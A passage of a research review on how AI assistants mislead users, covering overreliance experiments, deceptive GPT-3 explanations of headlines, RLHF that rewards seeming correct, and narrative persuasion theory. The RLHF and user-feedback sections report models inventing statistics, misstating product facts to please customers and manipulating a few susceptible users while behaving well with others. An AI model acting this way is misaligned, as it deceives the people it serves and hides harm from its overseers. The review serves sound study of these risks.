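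Part of the rise in confidence could be an artefact, since people rated their confidence after every question, including the ones they declined. But even if everyone who declined gave a rating of zero, average confidence on the questions people answered without AI would have been only about 36.

The extra wrong answers replaced correct answers as well as refusals to answer. In Study 3, with no money at stake, people without AI declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. People with AI got 87% wrong. Of the 47-point difference, 30 points correspond to questions people would have declined and 17 to questions they would have got right.

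Putting money at stake helped a little in Study 3. People asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions when mistakes cost them money, compared with 5.27 when they did not, and more of their answers were right. Even so, at the rates in the table, someone with AI would have lost about 36 cents over six questions and someone without it about 3 cents, while a person who declined every question would have lost nothing. The researchers had expected the AI to weaken the effect of money on declining, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments.

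Participants could not see that the advice was bad, so they may have been delegating sensibly when they followed it, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that they cannot have been. Someone whose chatbot is usually right about films has some reason to believe it about a turtle. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all failed on one of the six questions but were frequently right on the others, so with a better model the same deference might well have raised accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't establish how often people decline when the advice is usually right.

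They also suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond. The figures fit a simpler account at least as well, in which the AI made people more confident that they were right but left the threshold unchanged. When a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, people can expect to gain by answering whenever their chance of being right is above 50%. With money at stake, people who had AI rated their confidence at 73.5 on average, so most of them had good reason to answer, given what they believed. People without AI averaged 37.7 and still declined only 21% of the time. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to compare how often equally confident people with and without AI decline to answer. Confidence alone cannot explain the results, however, since some participants evidently had doubts that they acted on only when a mistake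 cost them money.

It is less clear that people came to overrate their own knowledge. They reported their confidence in the answer, and someone who copies an answer from a source she trusts can be confident in it without thinking that she knew it. Better evidence comes from work cited by Marcoccia and colleagues, in which Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching the internet leads people to overrate how well they can explain things themselves. An AI could plausibly have a stronger effect, because a chatbot gives one decisive answer while a search may turn up sources that disagree. Testing this would require an experiment that asks people about their own understanding.

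### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Six film questions give people little chance to discover that an assistant is unreliable. Participants had more chance in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). They answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an AI advisor for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the advisor to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to lie, but told participants only that it might not always be correct.

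In the first four conversations, the AI built a track record by arguing for the right answer every time with some participants and the wrong answer every time with others. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the AI always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether she switched to its answer. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one she had been unsure about, and the AI was right about half the time. In the third experiment, it was the question she had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI was always wrong.

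| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the correct answers | Switched, after an AI that had always been right | Switched, after an AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unsure | yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | unsure | no | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | sure and correct | yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | sure and correct | no | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row could be due to chance. With feedback, people trusted the always-wrong AI much less, though in the first experiment it still persuaded 61% of them after four straight errors. Those participants had failed to learn from its errors, since on a two-choice question they could have found the right answer by choosing the opposite of what it advised.

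People without feedback could partly tell when the AI was wrong. In the third experiment, they switched to the AI's answer in 81% of the early disagreements where it was right and 48% of those where it was wrong. When the AI gave only an answer, with no conversation, the figures were 25% and 32%, so its arguments seem to have helped people tell the difference. People had been confident about these questions and may have known enough to spot a bad argument. They resisted some of the AI's false claims but did not trust it less in the fifth conversation. In the second experiment, participants rated the always-wrong AI as mistaken more often than the always-right one, yet followed both equally.

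Most of this trust was there from the start. A fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors. In the first conversation where advisor and participant disagreed, GPT-5 changed people's minds 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. Participants did not know in advance whether their advisor was an AI or a human, although 94% of those talking to GPT-5 guessed that it was an AI. GPT-5's messages were about four times as long as the human ones. The results of Steyvers and colleagues suggest that length could have contributed to the difference, but GPT-5 presumably also argued better, and the experiment did not vary length and argument quality separately.

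Feedback therefore corrects people's general level of trust, but it does much less to help them decide about a particular answer. The 67% in the table is the share of people with feedback whom the AI talked out of a correct answer they had been almost certain of, compared with 38% for the same AI among people without feedback. Learning that the assistant had been right four times out of four made people easier to mislead on the fifth. Their reasoning was reasonable, since the AI had already disagreed with them twice and been right both times, but it means users of a very reliable assistant are badly placed to catch its rare mistakes.

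Feedback also didn't reveal why the AI had been wrong. In the first experiment, people who had the always-wrong AI rated it almost as highly for making honest errors (5.7 out of 7) as for following instructions to mislead them (5.9), although it was in fact following such instructions. The distinction matters because someone who thinks an assistant is merely weak at physics may keep trusting it about money.

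The feedback in Jones and colleagues' study was immediate and unambiguous, and most of the participants were psychology students. Programmers sometimes get similar feedback when their code fails to run. People who ask about diet, careers or history may wait years for feedback or never get it, so the rows without feedback are a better guide for them.

People may judge an AI by how a conversation with it felt, and that can mislead them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had chatbots argue for or against a conspiracy theory with people who were uncertain about it. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief in the conspiracy, but a person can accept such a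 correction and still think well of the kind of system that misled her.

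## Explanations written to deceive, and training that rewards sounding right

A chatbot may argue for a falsehood because someone told it to, as the researchers did in the conspiracy experiment. Training that rewards answers people approve of may also lead it to do so without anyone intending it, because people approve of some wrong answers. Deliberate deception is easier to study because researchers can attach a false explanation to a false answer and measure the explanation's added effect.

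### Wrong verdicts on news headlines

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 589 people in the United States each judged 20 true or false headlines. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on it, and could then revise their rating. The verdict was wrong about half the time, which participants learned only at the end. About half the participants saw only the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation.

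The researchers generated the explanations by giving GPT-3 a headline followed by "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because" and having it complete the sentence. When the opening gave the wrong verdict, the explanation was deceptive. For example, one true headline reported that President Biden had visited American troops in Poland. After the "FALSE" opening, GPT-3 wrote that he had never done so and had visited troops in Germany instead.

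The table shows people's average ratings after they saw the verdict, calculated from the paper's regression coefficients.

| Headline | AI's verdict | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | right | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False | wrong | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True | right | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True | wrong | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Most of the harm came from the verdict. Compared with a correct verdict, an incorrect one with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.01. Adding a deceptive explanation moved each average another 0.25 points in the wrong direction.

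The paper gives larger figures for the added effect, 0.32 for false headlines (p = 0.009) and −0.72 for true ones (p = 0.0001), but these coefficients compare effects with each other. The 0.32 is the difference between what an explanation added to a wrong verdict (+0.25) and to a right one (−0.07). The same difference for true headlines is −0.40, and subtracting 0.32 from it gives −0.72.

When the AI's verdict was wrong, adding an explanation reversed people's judgment. On a five-point scale, they rated true headlines 0.22 points above false ones after a wrong verdict alone, but rated false headlines 0.28 points above true ones when the verdict came with an explanation. Explanations helped when the verdict was right, widening the gap in favour of true headlines from 1.94 to 2.16 points. The harm was a little over twice the benefit, so at these rates an AI would have to be right about 70%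 of the time before its explanations helped people, on balance, tell true headlines from false ones.

This extra effect may not carry over to other subjects. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports a sample of 1,192 because it includes a second group who judged trivia, such as whether the black box in a plane is black. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false trivia by 1.19 points, much more than for headlines, and deceptive explanations had no significant further effect. The researchers suggest that people have little personal stake in trivia and accept a verdict without needing reasons. If so, explanations matter most where people already have some view.

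### Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

The same group had reached a more modest conclusion in a smaller study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are just as convincing* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2022), which collected 1,792 judgments of 14 headlines from 128 people. On average, honest explanations raised accuracy by about 24 points and deceptive ones lowered it by about the same amount.

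In the 2025 paper, deceptive explanations changed people's ratings of false headlines by 0.68 points on average, compared with 0.39 for honest explanations. For true headlines, the average changes were 0.94 and 0.54 points. Both differences are statistically significant, though the researchers had not preregistered the comparison. The researchers suggest that novelty and emotional content, which help false news spread, may also make deceptive explanations persuasive.

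The honest and deceptive texts did not differ detectably in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity. This counts somewhat against emotional wording as the cause, although a test on 28 pairs of short texts would miss a modest difference. Better logic is not the cause, because the researchers classified half of the 28 deceptive explanations and half of the 28 honest ones as supporting their verdicts. They did not measure novelty, and the experiment cannot show whether deceptive explanations benefited from GPT-3's freedom to invent evidence to suit the verdict.

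Another possibility is that people had more room to move towards the wrong answer. The published figures imply that, before seeing the AI's output, people rated false headlines at about 2.0 on average and true ones at about 3.3. An honest explanation could therefore lower the average for false headlines by one point at most, while a deceptive one could raise it by three. Measured as a share of the available distance, honest explanations were more persuasive for false headlines (about 40%, compared with 23% for deceptive ones), but deceptive explanations were still more persuasive for true headlines (about 41%, compared with 31% for honest ones).

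Measured this way, whether an explanation called a headline true or false seems to matter more than whether the explanation was honest. Explanations of why a headline was false covered about 40% of the distance whether they were honest or deceptive, and explanations of why a headline was true covered less. In the 2022 study, explanations for "true" had the larger effect, changing accuracy by 31 and 37 points, compared with 17 and 11 for "false". With so few headlines, the choice of headlines could easily produce either pattern.

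These studies are therefore weak evidence that deception is persuasive in itself, but much better evidence that people did not reliably resist deceptive explanations more than honest ones. So readers can't assume an explanation is true because it convinced them.

### Logic, knowledge and trust as protection

Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid or invalid. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the verdict is right. GPT-3's false statement that Biden had never visited troops in Poland is valid because, if it were true, the headline would have to be false. The honest explanation for the same headline, that Biden had been in Poland in March, is invalid because he could have gone there without visiting any troops.

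For false headlines, deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were invalid (p = 0.02), by about 0.23 points based on the coefficients. For true headlines, validity made almost no difference.

The result for false headlines depends on only 11 items in the full list in the 2024 version, four with a valid deceptive explanation and seven with an invalid one. The four include a headline about Elon Musk offering to buy Facebook and delete it, while the seven include one about Dick Cheney being hanged at Guantánamo Bay. People may have resisted the seven because the headlines were absurd, regardless of what they thought of the logic. The published table also lists all 11,780 judgments, although only about half came with an explanation. A cleaner test would give different people valid and invalid explanations for the same headline.

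An exploratory analysis gives some further support to the idea that relevance matters. The researchers had GPT-4 estimate how strongly the public would think each deceptive explanation supported its verdict. Explanations with higher estimates changed beliefs more, for both true and false headlines, while estimates of how true the explanations sounded had no significant relation to belief. But the researchers did not ask readers for these judgments, so GPT-4's estimates may be wrong.

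Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot invalid arguments. This would help people reject explanations that don't support the verdict, but not lies that would support it if they were true. Anyone who judged the two explanations about Poland by logic alone would reject the honest one and accept the deceptive one. Such teaching would probably also help less now than at the time of the experiment, because current models are much better than GPT-3 at writing reasons that fit a verdict.

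Knowledge of the topic gave little protection against false headlines when a deceptive explanation came with the wrong verdict. After a wrong verdict without an explanation, people whose self-rated knowledge was one standard deviation higher believed false headlines 0.16 points less. After a deceptive explanation, they believed them only 0.05 points less. Explanations thus removed most of a small advantage but did not turn it into a clear disadvantage. The paper makes a stronger claim than these coefficients support, reporting that people who considered themselves knowledgeable were more likely to believe false headlines with deceptive explanations, perhaps out of overconfidence. Knowledge still helped with true headlines, which more knowledgeable people were better at continuing to believe after both kinds of wrong verdict.

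People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong verdicts, but adding an explanation had about the same extra effect on trusting and distrustful people. Distrust seems to have reduced the verdict's influence but not the explanation's. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some people may have reported high trust because the AI had just convinced them. Scores on a test of reflective thinking made no detectable difference. In the 2022 study, labeling the explanations as coming from an AI or a human fact-checker also made no detectable difference.

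### Training on approval

GPT-3 wrote the honest and deceptive explanations the same way, by continuing from a verdict it was given. A chatbot that makes a mistake and then justifies it does something similar, even though nobody asked it to deceive. Training can make such justifications more convincing.

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their judgments. The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher with the reward model. Even people who intend to reward correct answers can only reward answers that seem correct to them.

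In the notation of the first section, where p is the share of answers that are right and people accept right ones at rate a and wrong ones at rate b,

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × b.

Training can raise approval by making more answers right (p), making right answers more convincing (a), or making wrong answers more convincing (b), and the reward is the same for all three. If the questions are too hard for the model, p will barely rise, and most of the gain has to come from a and b. Ratings of explanations have the same weakness. Training on the ratings that Palod and colleagues collected would favour one-sided explanations over reasoning traces, although people told right answers from wrong ones at least as well with the traces.

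In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this happening with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They hired 35 people, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 engineering and computer-science students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one based on general preferences between chatbots and one based on judgments of this kind of task.

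| Task | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two possible answers. They used the full three minutes on reading-comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not making less effort.

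Training made errors in the explanations harder to notice. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its made-up evidence more believable. In one case it invented statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The model's programs also became harder to read but passed the simple tests that evaluators wrote. One program passed every such test but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluators' first test.

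### What the re-examination found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found faults in the training code of the study, which many readers had taken as evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes how they examined the code and reran part of the experiment. They found that the code had cut the passages so short that the answers to about 86% to 88% of the questions could no longer be determined, and that the reward model had never seen the passages. In their reruns with the original set-up, the model learned to give the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions.

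In the formula, p could hardly rise, and the reward model could not have rewarded an increase. The three researchers then used a newer model, supplied the full passages and made the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for much of the improvement.

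The correction undermines the claim that standard training produced the effect, but the evaluators' error rates still measure how convincing those particular models had become. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose, to imitate judges who can't check everything. That setup is realistic enough, but the paper did not mention it, and it makes misleading answers much more likely.

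The re-examination reran only one of the three cases, and the programming task had a milder version of the problem, with roughly a third of the prompts cut short. More importantly, nobody repeated the human evaluation. At 72% accuracy, 28% of answers are still wrong, and we don't know whether training made those answers more convincing.

### When the truth is available but unwelcome

The ICLR post does not dispute that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and notes that this has already happened in commercial systems whose developers trained on user feedback. Paid evaluators often have instructions to look for errors, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up may just be pleased. One easy way to please users is to agree with what they already believe. A later section covers this tendency, called sycophancy.

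Unlike in Wen and colleagues' set-up, a shopping assistant can have all the facts and still gain by misstating them. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a small model, Llama-3-8B, before and after training for user satisfaction. A simulated customer wanted a certain feature, and the researchers controlled what the assistant knew about whether the cheapest product had it.

| What the assistant's data showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
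|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The missing-passage problem cannot explain the last row, because the assistant had the correct information. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to estimate the probability the model assigned to the feature being present. They concluded that training had weakened the link between these probabilities and the model's claims more than it had made the probabilities less accurate. A customer could not notice this, because only the assistant could see the product data.

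The results depended on when customers gave feedback. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025), which introduced this training set-up, compared ratings given right after the conversation with ratings given after the customer had learned what the purchase was like. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the real value of customers' choices fell below zero, so they would have been better off buying nothing. With delayed ratings, both rose. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. The model trained on immediate ratings told her that two had it, while the model trained on delayed ratings told her that none did.

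An average can also hide the harm if only a few users are easy to mislead. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on simulated feedback in which as few as 2% of users rewarded manipulation. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations might see nothing wrong.

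In both lines of work, language models or other simulations replaced the people giving feedback during training. The results therefore show the direction of the incentive better than its strength in commercial chatbots, whose developers can also reward accuracy. The comparison of immediate and delayed ratings is still informative, because the task and the type of model stayed the same. The assistant learned to mislead customers when they rated what it had told them, but doing so no longer improved its ratings once customers were rating their actual purchases.

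## Why a false story can fit the data better than the true one

The simulated customers in the previous section could not catch the assistant's false claims because only the assistant could see the product data. But people can also prefer a false explanation to the true one when everyone has the same facts. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) gives the example of a voter who correctly sees that interest rates and prices are rising together but wrongly blames the central bank for the inflation it is trying to fight.

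*Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents a theory of how one person can exploit such mistakes in another. A narrator cannot hide or change the data and can only offer a story about them, which is a causal account of which facts matter and what they imply. Estate agents do this when they tell buyers that houses in a neighbourhood are expensive because of the schools. The receiver, who needs an interpretation of the data, has prior beliefs and a default, which is the interpretation she would use if nobody offered her another.

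### How the receiver chooses

In the theory, the receiver adopts whichever interpretation makes the data she has seen most probable. An interpretation is the formal version of a story (economists call it a "model"). It consists of the probabilities that the story gives to the data under each possible state of the world. Its fit is the average of those probabilities, weighted by the receiver's prior beliefs:

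fit(m) = Σ P(ω) × m(h | ω), where the sum runs over every state ω.

Here m is the interpretation and h is the history, or data. Each ω (omega) is one state the world might be in, and P(ω) is how probable the receiver thought that state was before she saw the data. The last term, m(h | ω), is the probability of the data in that state according to the interpretation. If d is her default, she switches to the narrator's m when

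fit(m) ≥ fit(d).

She then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, as if the interpretation she chose were certainly true.

In the working-paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019) illustrate this with an investor who is deciding whether to back a founder's sixth startup. The founder's first two startups failed and the next three succeeded. The investor wants to know the founder's chance of success, θ (theta), and at first considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the true story is that the same θ governs all the founder's startups, and the investor assumes this by default. For a given θ, the probability of two failures followed by three successes is (1 − θ)² × θ³. The average of this over all values of θ is 1/60, so the true story has a fit of about 1.7%. With these prior beliefs, the investor's estimate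 of the next startup's chance of success is the number of past successes plus one, divided by the number of past startups plus two, which is 4/7, or 57%.

The founder wants a higher forecast, so he says that he was a different man after the second failure and that only the last three startups count. His story has one success rate for the first two startups and a new, independent one for the last three. The average probability of two failures is 1/3 and that of three successes is 1/4, so the story's fit is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, or 8.3%. The forecast, based on three successes in three attempts, is 4/5. The false story makes the data five times as probable as the true one does, and the investor adopts it.

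The false story fits better because two separate success rates can make both the failures and the successes likely, while no single rate can. The extra flexibility does not always help. For two failures in a row, a single rate has a fit of 1/3, while a separate rate for each startup has a fit of only 1/4.

The founder could also have put the break somewhere else. The same calculation gives these results:

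| Startups that count | Fit | Forecast for the sixth startup |
|---|---|---|
| All five (the truth) | 1/60 | 57% |
| Last four | 1/40 | 67% |
| Last three | 1/12 | 80% |
| Last two | 1/36 | 75% |
| Last one | 1/60 | 67% |

Every one of the false stories fits the data at least as well as the truth. The order of the results happens to help the founder, but this is not unusual. If all five startups have the same rate, and that rate could have been anything from 0 to 1, about 37% of the time a founder can find a break that raises the forecast and fits at least as well as the truth.

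Two failures followed by three successes are mild evidence of a change, so the investor is not being foolish. Suppose she had at first thought a change was as likely as not, with all four dates equally likely. If she then weighed all five stories properly, her forecast would be 70%. The remaining 10 points come from adopting the one story the founder offered and ignoring the others.

### Why a good fit limits persuasion

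A narrator cannot make the receiver believe just anything, because a story that fits well cannot change her beliefs very much. This follows from Bayes' rule, which gives her new belief in a state ω as

posterior(ω) = P(ω) × m(h | ω) / fit(m).

Dividing both sides by P(ω) gives the factor by which her belief in ω has grown:

posterior(ω) / P(ω) = m(h | ω) / fit(m).

Since m(h | ω) is a probability, it is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1/fit(m). A story with a fit of 1/4 can make a state at most four times as probable as it was before. And since the receiver adopts only stories that fit at least as well as her default,

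posterior(ω) / P(ω) ≤ 1 / fit(d).

Schwartzstein and Sunderam measure movement, the shift in the receiver's beliefs, by the largest of these factors across all states. They also prove that, conversely, a narrator can bring about any belief within this limit if the receiver is open to every possible interpretation. Intuitively, data that the receiver should have expected all along give her little reason to change her mind.

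Their example is an investor called Pat, who thinks that 20% of actively managed funds are good. He is considering a fund that had high returns last year, and will invest only if he thinks it is at least 50% likely to be good. His default assumption is that 75% of good funds and 25% of bad ones have high returns, so the fit is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%. His belief that the fund is good rises to 43%, so he doesn't invest.

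A broker who wants Pat to invest could say that all good funds have high returns and bad ones never do. If Pat believed this, he would be certain that the fund is good. But he thinks only 20% of funds are good, so the story has a fit of 20%. His default explanation has a fit of 35%, so he keeps it. The broker's best option is to say that all good funds and 18.75% of bad ones have high returns. This story matches the default's fit and raises Pat's belief that the fund is good to 20/35, or 57%, so he invests. If Pat had thought that only 10% of funds were good, his default would have had a fit of 30%, and no story could have raised his belief above 33%.

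### Noisy data and long records

Pat is easier to mislead when the data are more surprising, even if they are no more informative. Suppose that returns can also be very high, and that under his default this happens to 15% of good funds and 5% of bad ones. The ratio is still three to one, so without the broker he would again end up at 43%. But the fit of his default is now only 7%, so the limit on his belief, 20% divided by 7%, is above 1 and rules nothing out. The broker can tell him that good funds always have very high returns and bad ones never do. This story fits better, at 20%, so Pat becomes certain that the fund is good.

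Noise likewise makes it easier for a false story to fit the data better than the true one. When a process nearly always produces the same result, the true story gives that result a high probability, so it is hard for a false story to fit better. When the results are mostly chance, even the true story gives a low probability to whatever happened, because so many other things could have happened. For example, any particular sequence of ten tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Someone who tells the truth about such data has to leave most of the pattern unexplained, but a narrator can fit all of it by inventing reasons for results that were due to chance.

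Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply this to the search for patterns in share prices. An investment advice firm claimed that Amazon's share price in January 2019 was bouncing between a floor and a ceiling. By their calculation, the recorded prices were four times as probable under this story as under the standard view that prices move at random. The firm had the advantage of choosing the floor and ceiling after seeing the prices.

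A longer record can make the receiver easier to mislead. In the startup example, the true story has a fit of 1/60, so the founder can make a range of success rates up to 60 times as probable as before. If the investor were open to every interpretation, the founder could get her to put all her belief in the top sixtieth of success rates, for a forecast of about 99%. After ten startups with five successes, the fit of the true story would be 1/2,772, and the limit would rise from 60 times to 2,772 times.

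The story behind the 99% absurdly implies that the best founders always fail twice and then succeed three times, and that nobody else ever does. Schwartzstein and Sunderam acknowledge that real receivers won't accept every story, so they also simulated coin tosses with a narrator who could say only that the most recent tosses counted, and a receiver who believed the truth by default. The receiver's average error still grew with the length of the record, because a longer record gives the narrator more places to start counting. If the narrator could drop only the first one, two or three tosses, the error would fade as the record grew.

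Extra data help people reject a false story when the data are not open to interpretation. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that enough data with only one possible reading will rule out any given false belief, but if the data have many possible readings, enough of them will let a narrator bring about any belief that the unambiguous data have not excluded. For example, a US presidential candidate and her opponents can each interpret her long political career in their own favour, but no interpretation can make a 29-year-old eligible, because the minimum age is 35.

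### Four assumptions about receivers

The theory makes four main assumptions about receivers:

- They do not invent new stories themselves, although they can judge the ones they hear. Schwartzstein and Sunderam compare them to a comedian's audience, who can tell whether a joke is funny but are worse at coming up with one.
- They have no prior view of which stories are plausible, and go by fit alone.
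- They do not discount a story because its source is biased.
- They ignore the fact that the narrator chose the story after seeing the data.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider relaxing some of these assumptions. Receivers could assign each story a prior weight after hearing it and multiply the story's fit by that weight. An investor who found a constant success rate more than five times as plausible as a change after the second startup would then keep the true story. This is probably the most important qualification, since people find some stories far-fetched however well they fit.

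A sceptical receiver could mark down the fit of any story that serves the narrator's interests. If she reduces the fit by a share σ (sigma), the limit on how much her belief in a state can grow falls to (1 − σ) / fit(d). She would still accept the founder's story after halving its fit, since 1/24 is more than 1/60, and would reject it only if she reduced its fit by more than 80%. Scepticism will also sometimes lead her to reject a true story that happens to suit the narrator.

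Receivers could also average the stories they hear, weighting each by its fit, instead of choosing one. The startup investor's forecast would then be 76% instead of 80%. But averaging would make Pat easier to mislead. The claim that only good funds have high returns would no longer have to fit the data better than his default story to influence him. It would raise his belief to 64%, whereas the broker could raise it to at most 57% when Pat chose one story.

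These changes leave in place the assumption that receivers ignore when the narrator chose the story. That timing matters because a false story chosen before seeing any data can rarely fit much better than the true one. The ratio of the false story's fit to the true story's fit averages at most 1 across all the histories that the true process could produce. The false story can therefore fit at least five times as well as the truth at most one time in five, and at least 100 times as well at most one time in 100. This limit does not apply to a narrator who looks at the data first and then chooses among many stories. A receiver who is impressed by the fit treats the story as if it had predicted the data, when the narrator made it to match them.

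The management book *Good to Great*, by Jim Collins, is an example. Collins selected 11 companies whose shares had done exceptionally well for 15 years and looked for what set them apart. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate that, on the data available at the time, a story in which these companies had changed for the better fitted eight times as well as one in which their average return had always been the same. In the nearly 20 years after publication, the companies did slightly worse than the market. On the longer record, the story of a change fits 25% worse than the story of no change. The book was still one of the five best-selling business books in 2016–2017.

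New data can expose a false story, but a narrator can often revise the story in time. Even a receiver who insists on consistency may be misled, because the narrator can say that there is nothing to learn from the data so far and offer the story meant to persuade her only when she has to decide. The theory assumes that narrators can find such stories, which the next section discusses. It also covers competing narrators and private messages tailored to each receiver, which a later section discusses.

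### A test with advisors and investors

Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested whether people choose stories by how well they fit the data. In an online experiment, an advisor and an investor both saw whether a fictional company had succeeded or failed in each of ten years. They knew that the company had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success could change only when the chief executive did. The advisor sent the investor a message giving the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. The investor then estimated the current chance of success, and a more accurate estimate made her more likely to win a bonus. A third of the advisors gained from an accurate estimate, a third from a high one and a third from a low one. Investors did not know which kind of advisor they had.

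In one version, 180 advisors knew the true process and 180 investors did not. In another version of the same size, advisors knew no more than investors, and investors knew this. In both, advisors moved investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisors. The second result is more striking, because standard economic theory holds that people listen to those who know more, and so predicts no persuasion when advisors have no extra knowledge.

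The participants in the version with equal knowledge then played five more rounds, in which each investor received one message from a human advisor and one from a computer, and had to choose the more accurate one. In the first of these rounds, the computer sent the true process, and investors chose the human advisor's story 49% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A third of the human advisors gained from accuracy, so this figure doesn't measure how often deceptive stories beat the truth.

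The other four rounds measured the effect of fit. The computer always gave the true current chance of success. The year of the change and the earlier chance were either chosen to fit the data as well as possible or picked at random. Investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story when the computer's story fitted well (95% interval: about 3 to 12 points). This is good evidence that a better fit makes a story more persuasive, because the company's record and the computer's claim about the present were the same in both cases.

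A better fit made investors more likely to adopt a story, but it did not guarantee adoption as it does in the theory. Barron and Fries scored each story's fit from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible fit to that company's record. They estimated that an extra 0.1 raised the chance that an investor would adopt the story by 3.2 percentage points. By the same estimate, investors would choose a story with a perfect score over one with a score of zero only about 80% of the time.

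Advisors behaved as if they understood the trade-off between how well a story fits the data and how far it moves beliefs. Those who gained from high estimates overstated the current chance of success and gave lower figures for the earlier chance, which helped their story fit the record. When the computer's story fitted better, advisors sent stories that fitted better too, and those with a conflict of interest exaggerated less.

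In a separate comparison, 180 investors saw whole messages and another 180 saw only the claim about the current chance. On average, the rest of the message did not affect how closely investors followed the claim. But the estimates imply that the best-fitting explanation moved investors 0.8 points closer to the claim, on a scale of 0 to 100, and the worst-fitting one moved them 3.1 points further away.

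Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors, each with 180 participants. They told investors what their advisor stood to gain, asked investors to interpret the record themselves before hearing from the advisor, or hid the record from the advisor. Without any of these measures, investors whose advisor had a conflict of interest missed the true chance by 15.3 points on average. The measures changed this error by −0.7, +0.5 and −0.1 points, none of which was statistically significant. Telling investors about the advisor's incentives helped more when the advisor was lying. But about 30% of the messages from advisors with a conflict of interest were truthful, and investors may have trusted those too little.

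False stories did not persuade less when the advisors could not see the data. This is a problem for the theory that such stories persuade because narrators fit them to the data. One possible explanation is that these advisors knew the true process, so they could guess roughly what the data looked like and adjust their stories to that.

Some people may choose between explanations without considering how well they fit the data. An encyclopedia entry by Barron and Fries (2024), also called *Narrative Persuasion*, describes an experiment in which Ambuehl and Thysen asked people to choose between causal explanations of the same data. About 40% of the students used the data to rule out explanations, and the share was markedly lower in the general population. Other common rules were to pick the explanation that implied the highest payoff or the smallest investment. People who follow these rules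 could believe a false story even if it fits the data badly.

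## How language models produce a causal story for almost any pattern

The theory in the previous section assumes that a narrator can find a story that fits the data and serves his purpose. Lawyers, lobbyists and analysts are paid partly to do this, which suggests that it is not always easy. Language models have made it much cheaper, and several recent experiments measure what a narrator can now do with a few dollars and a few hours.

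### Why finding the right facts can be hard

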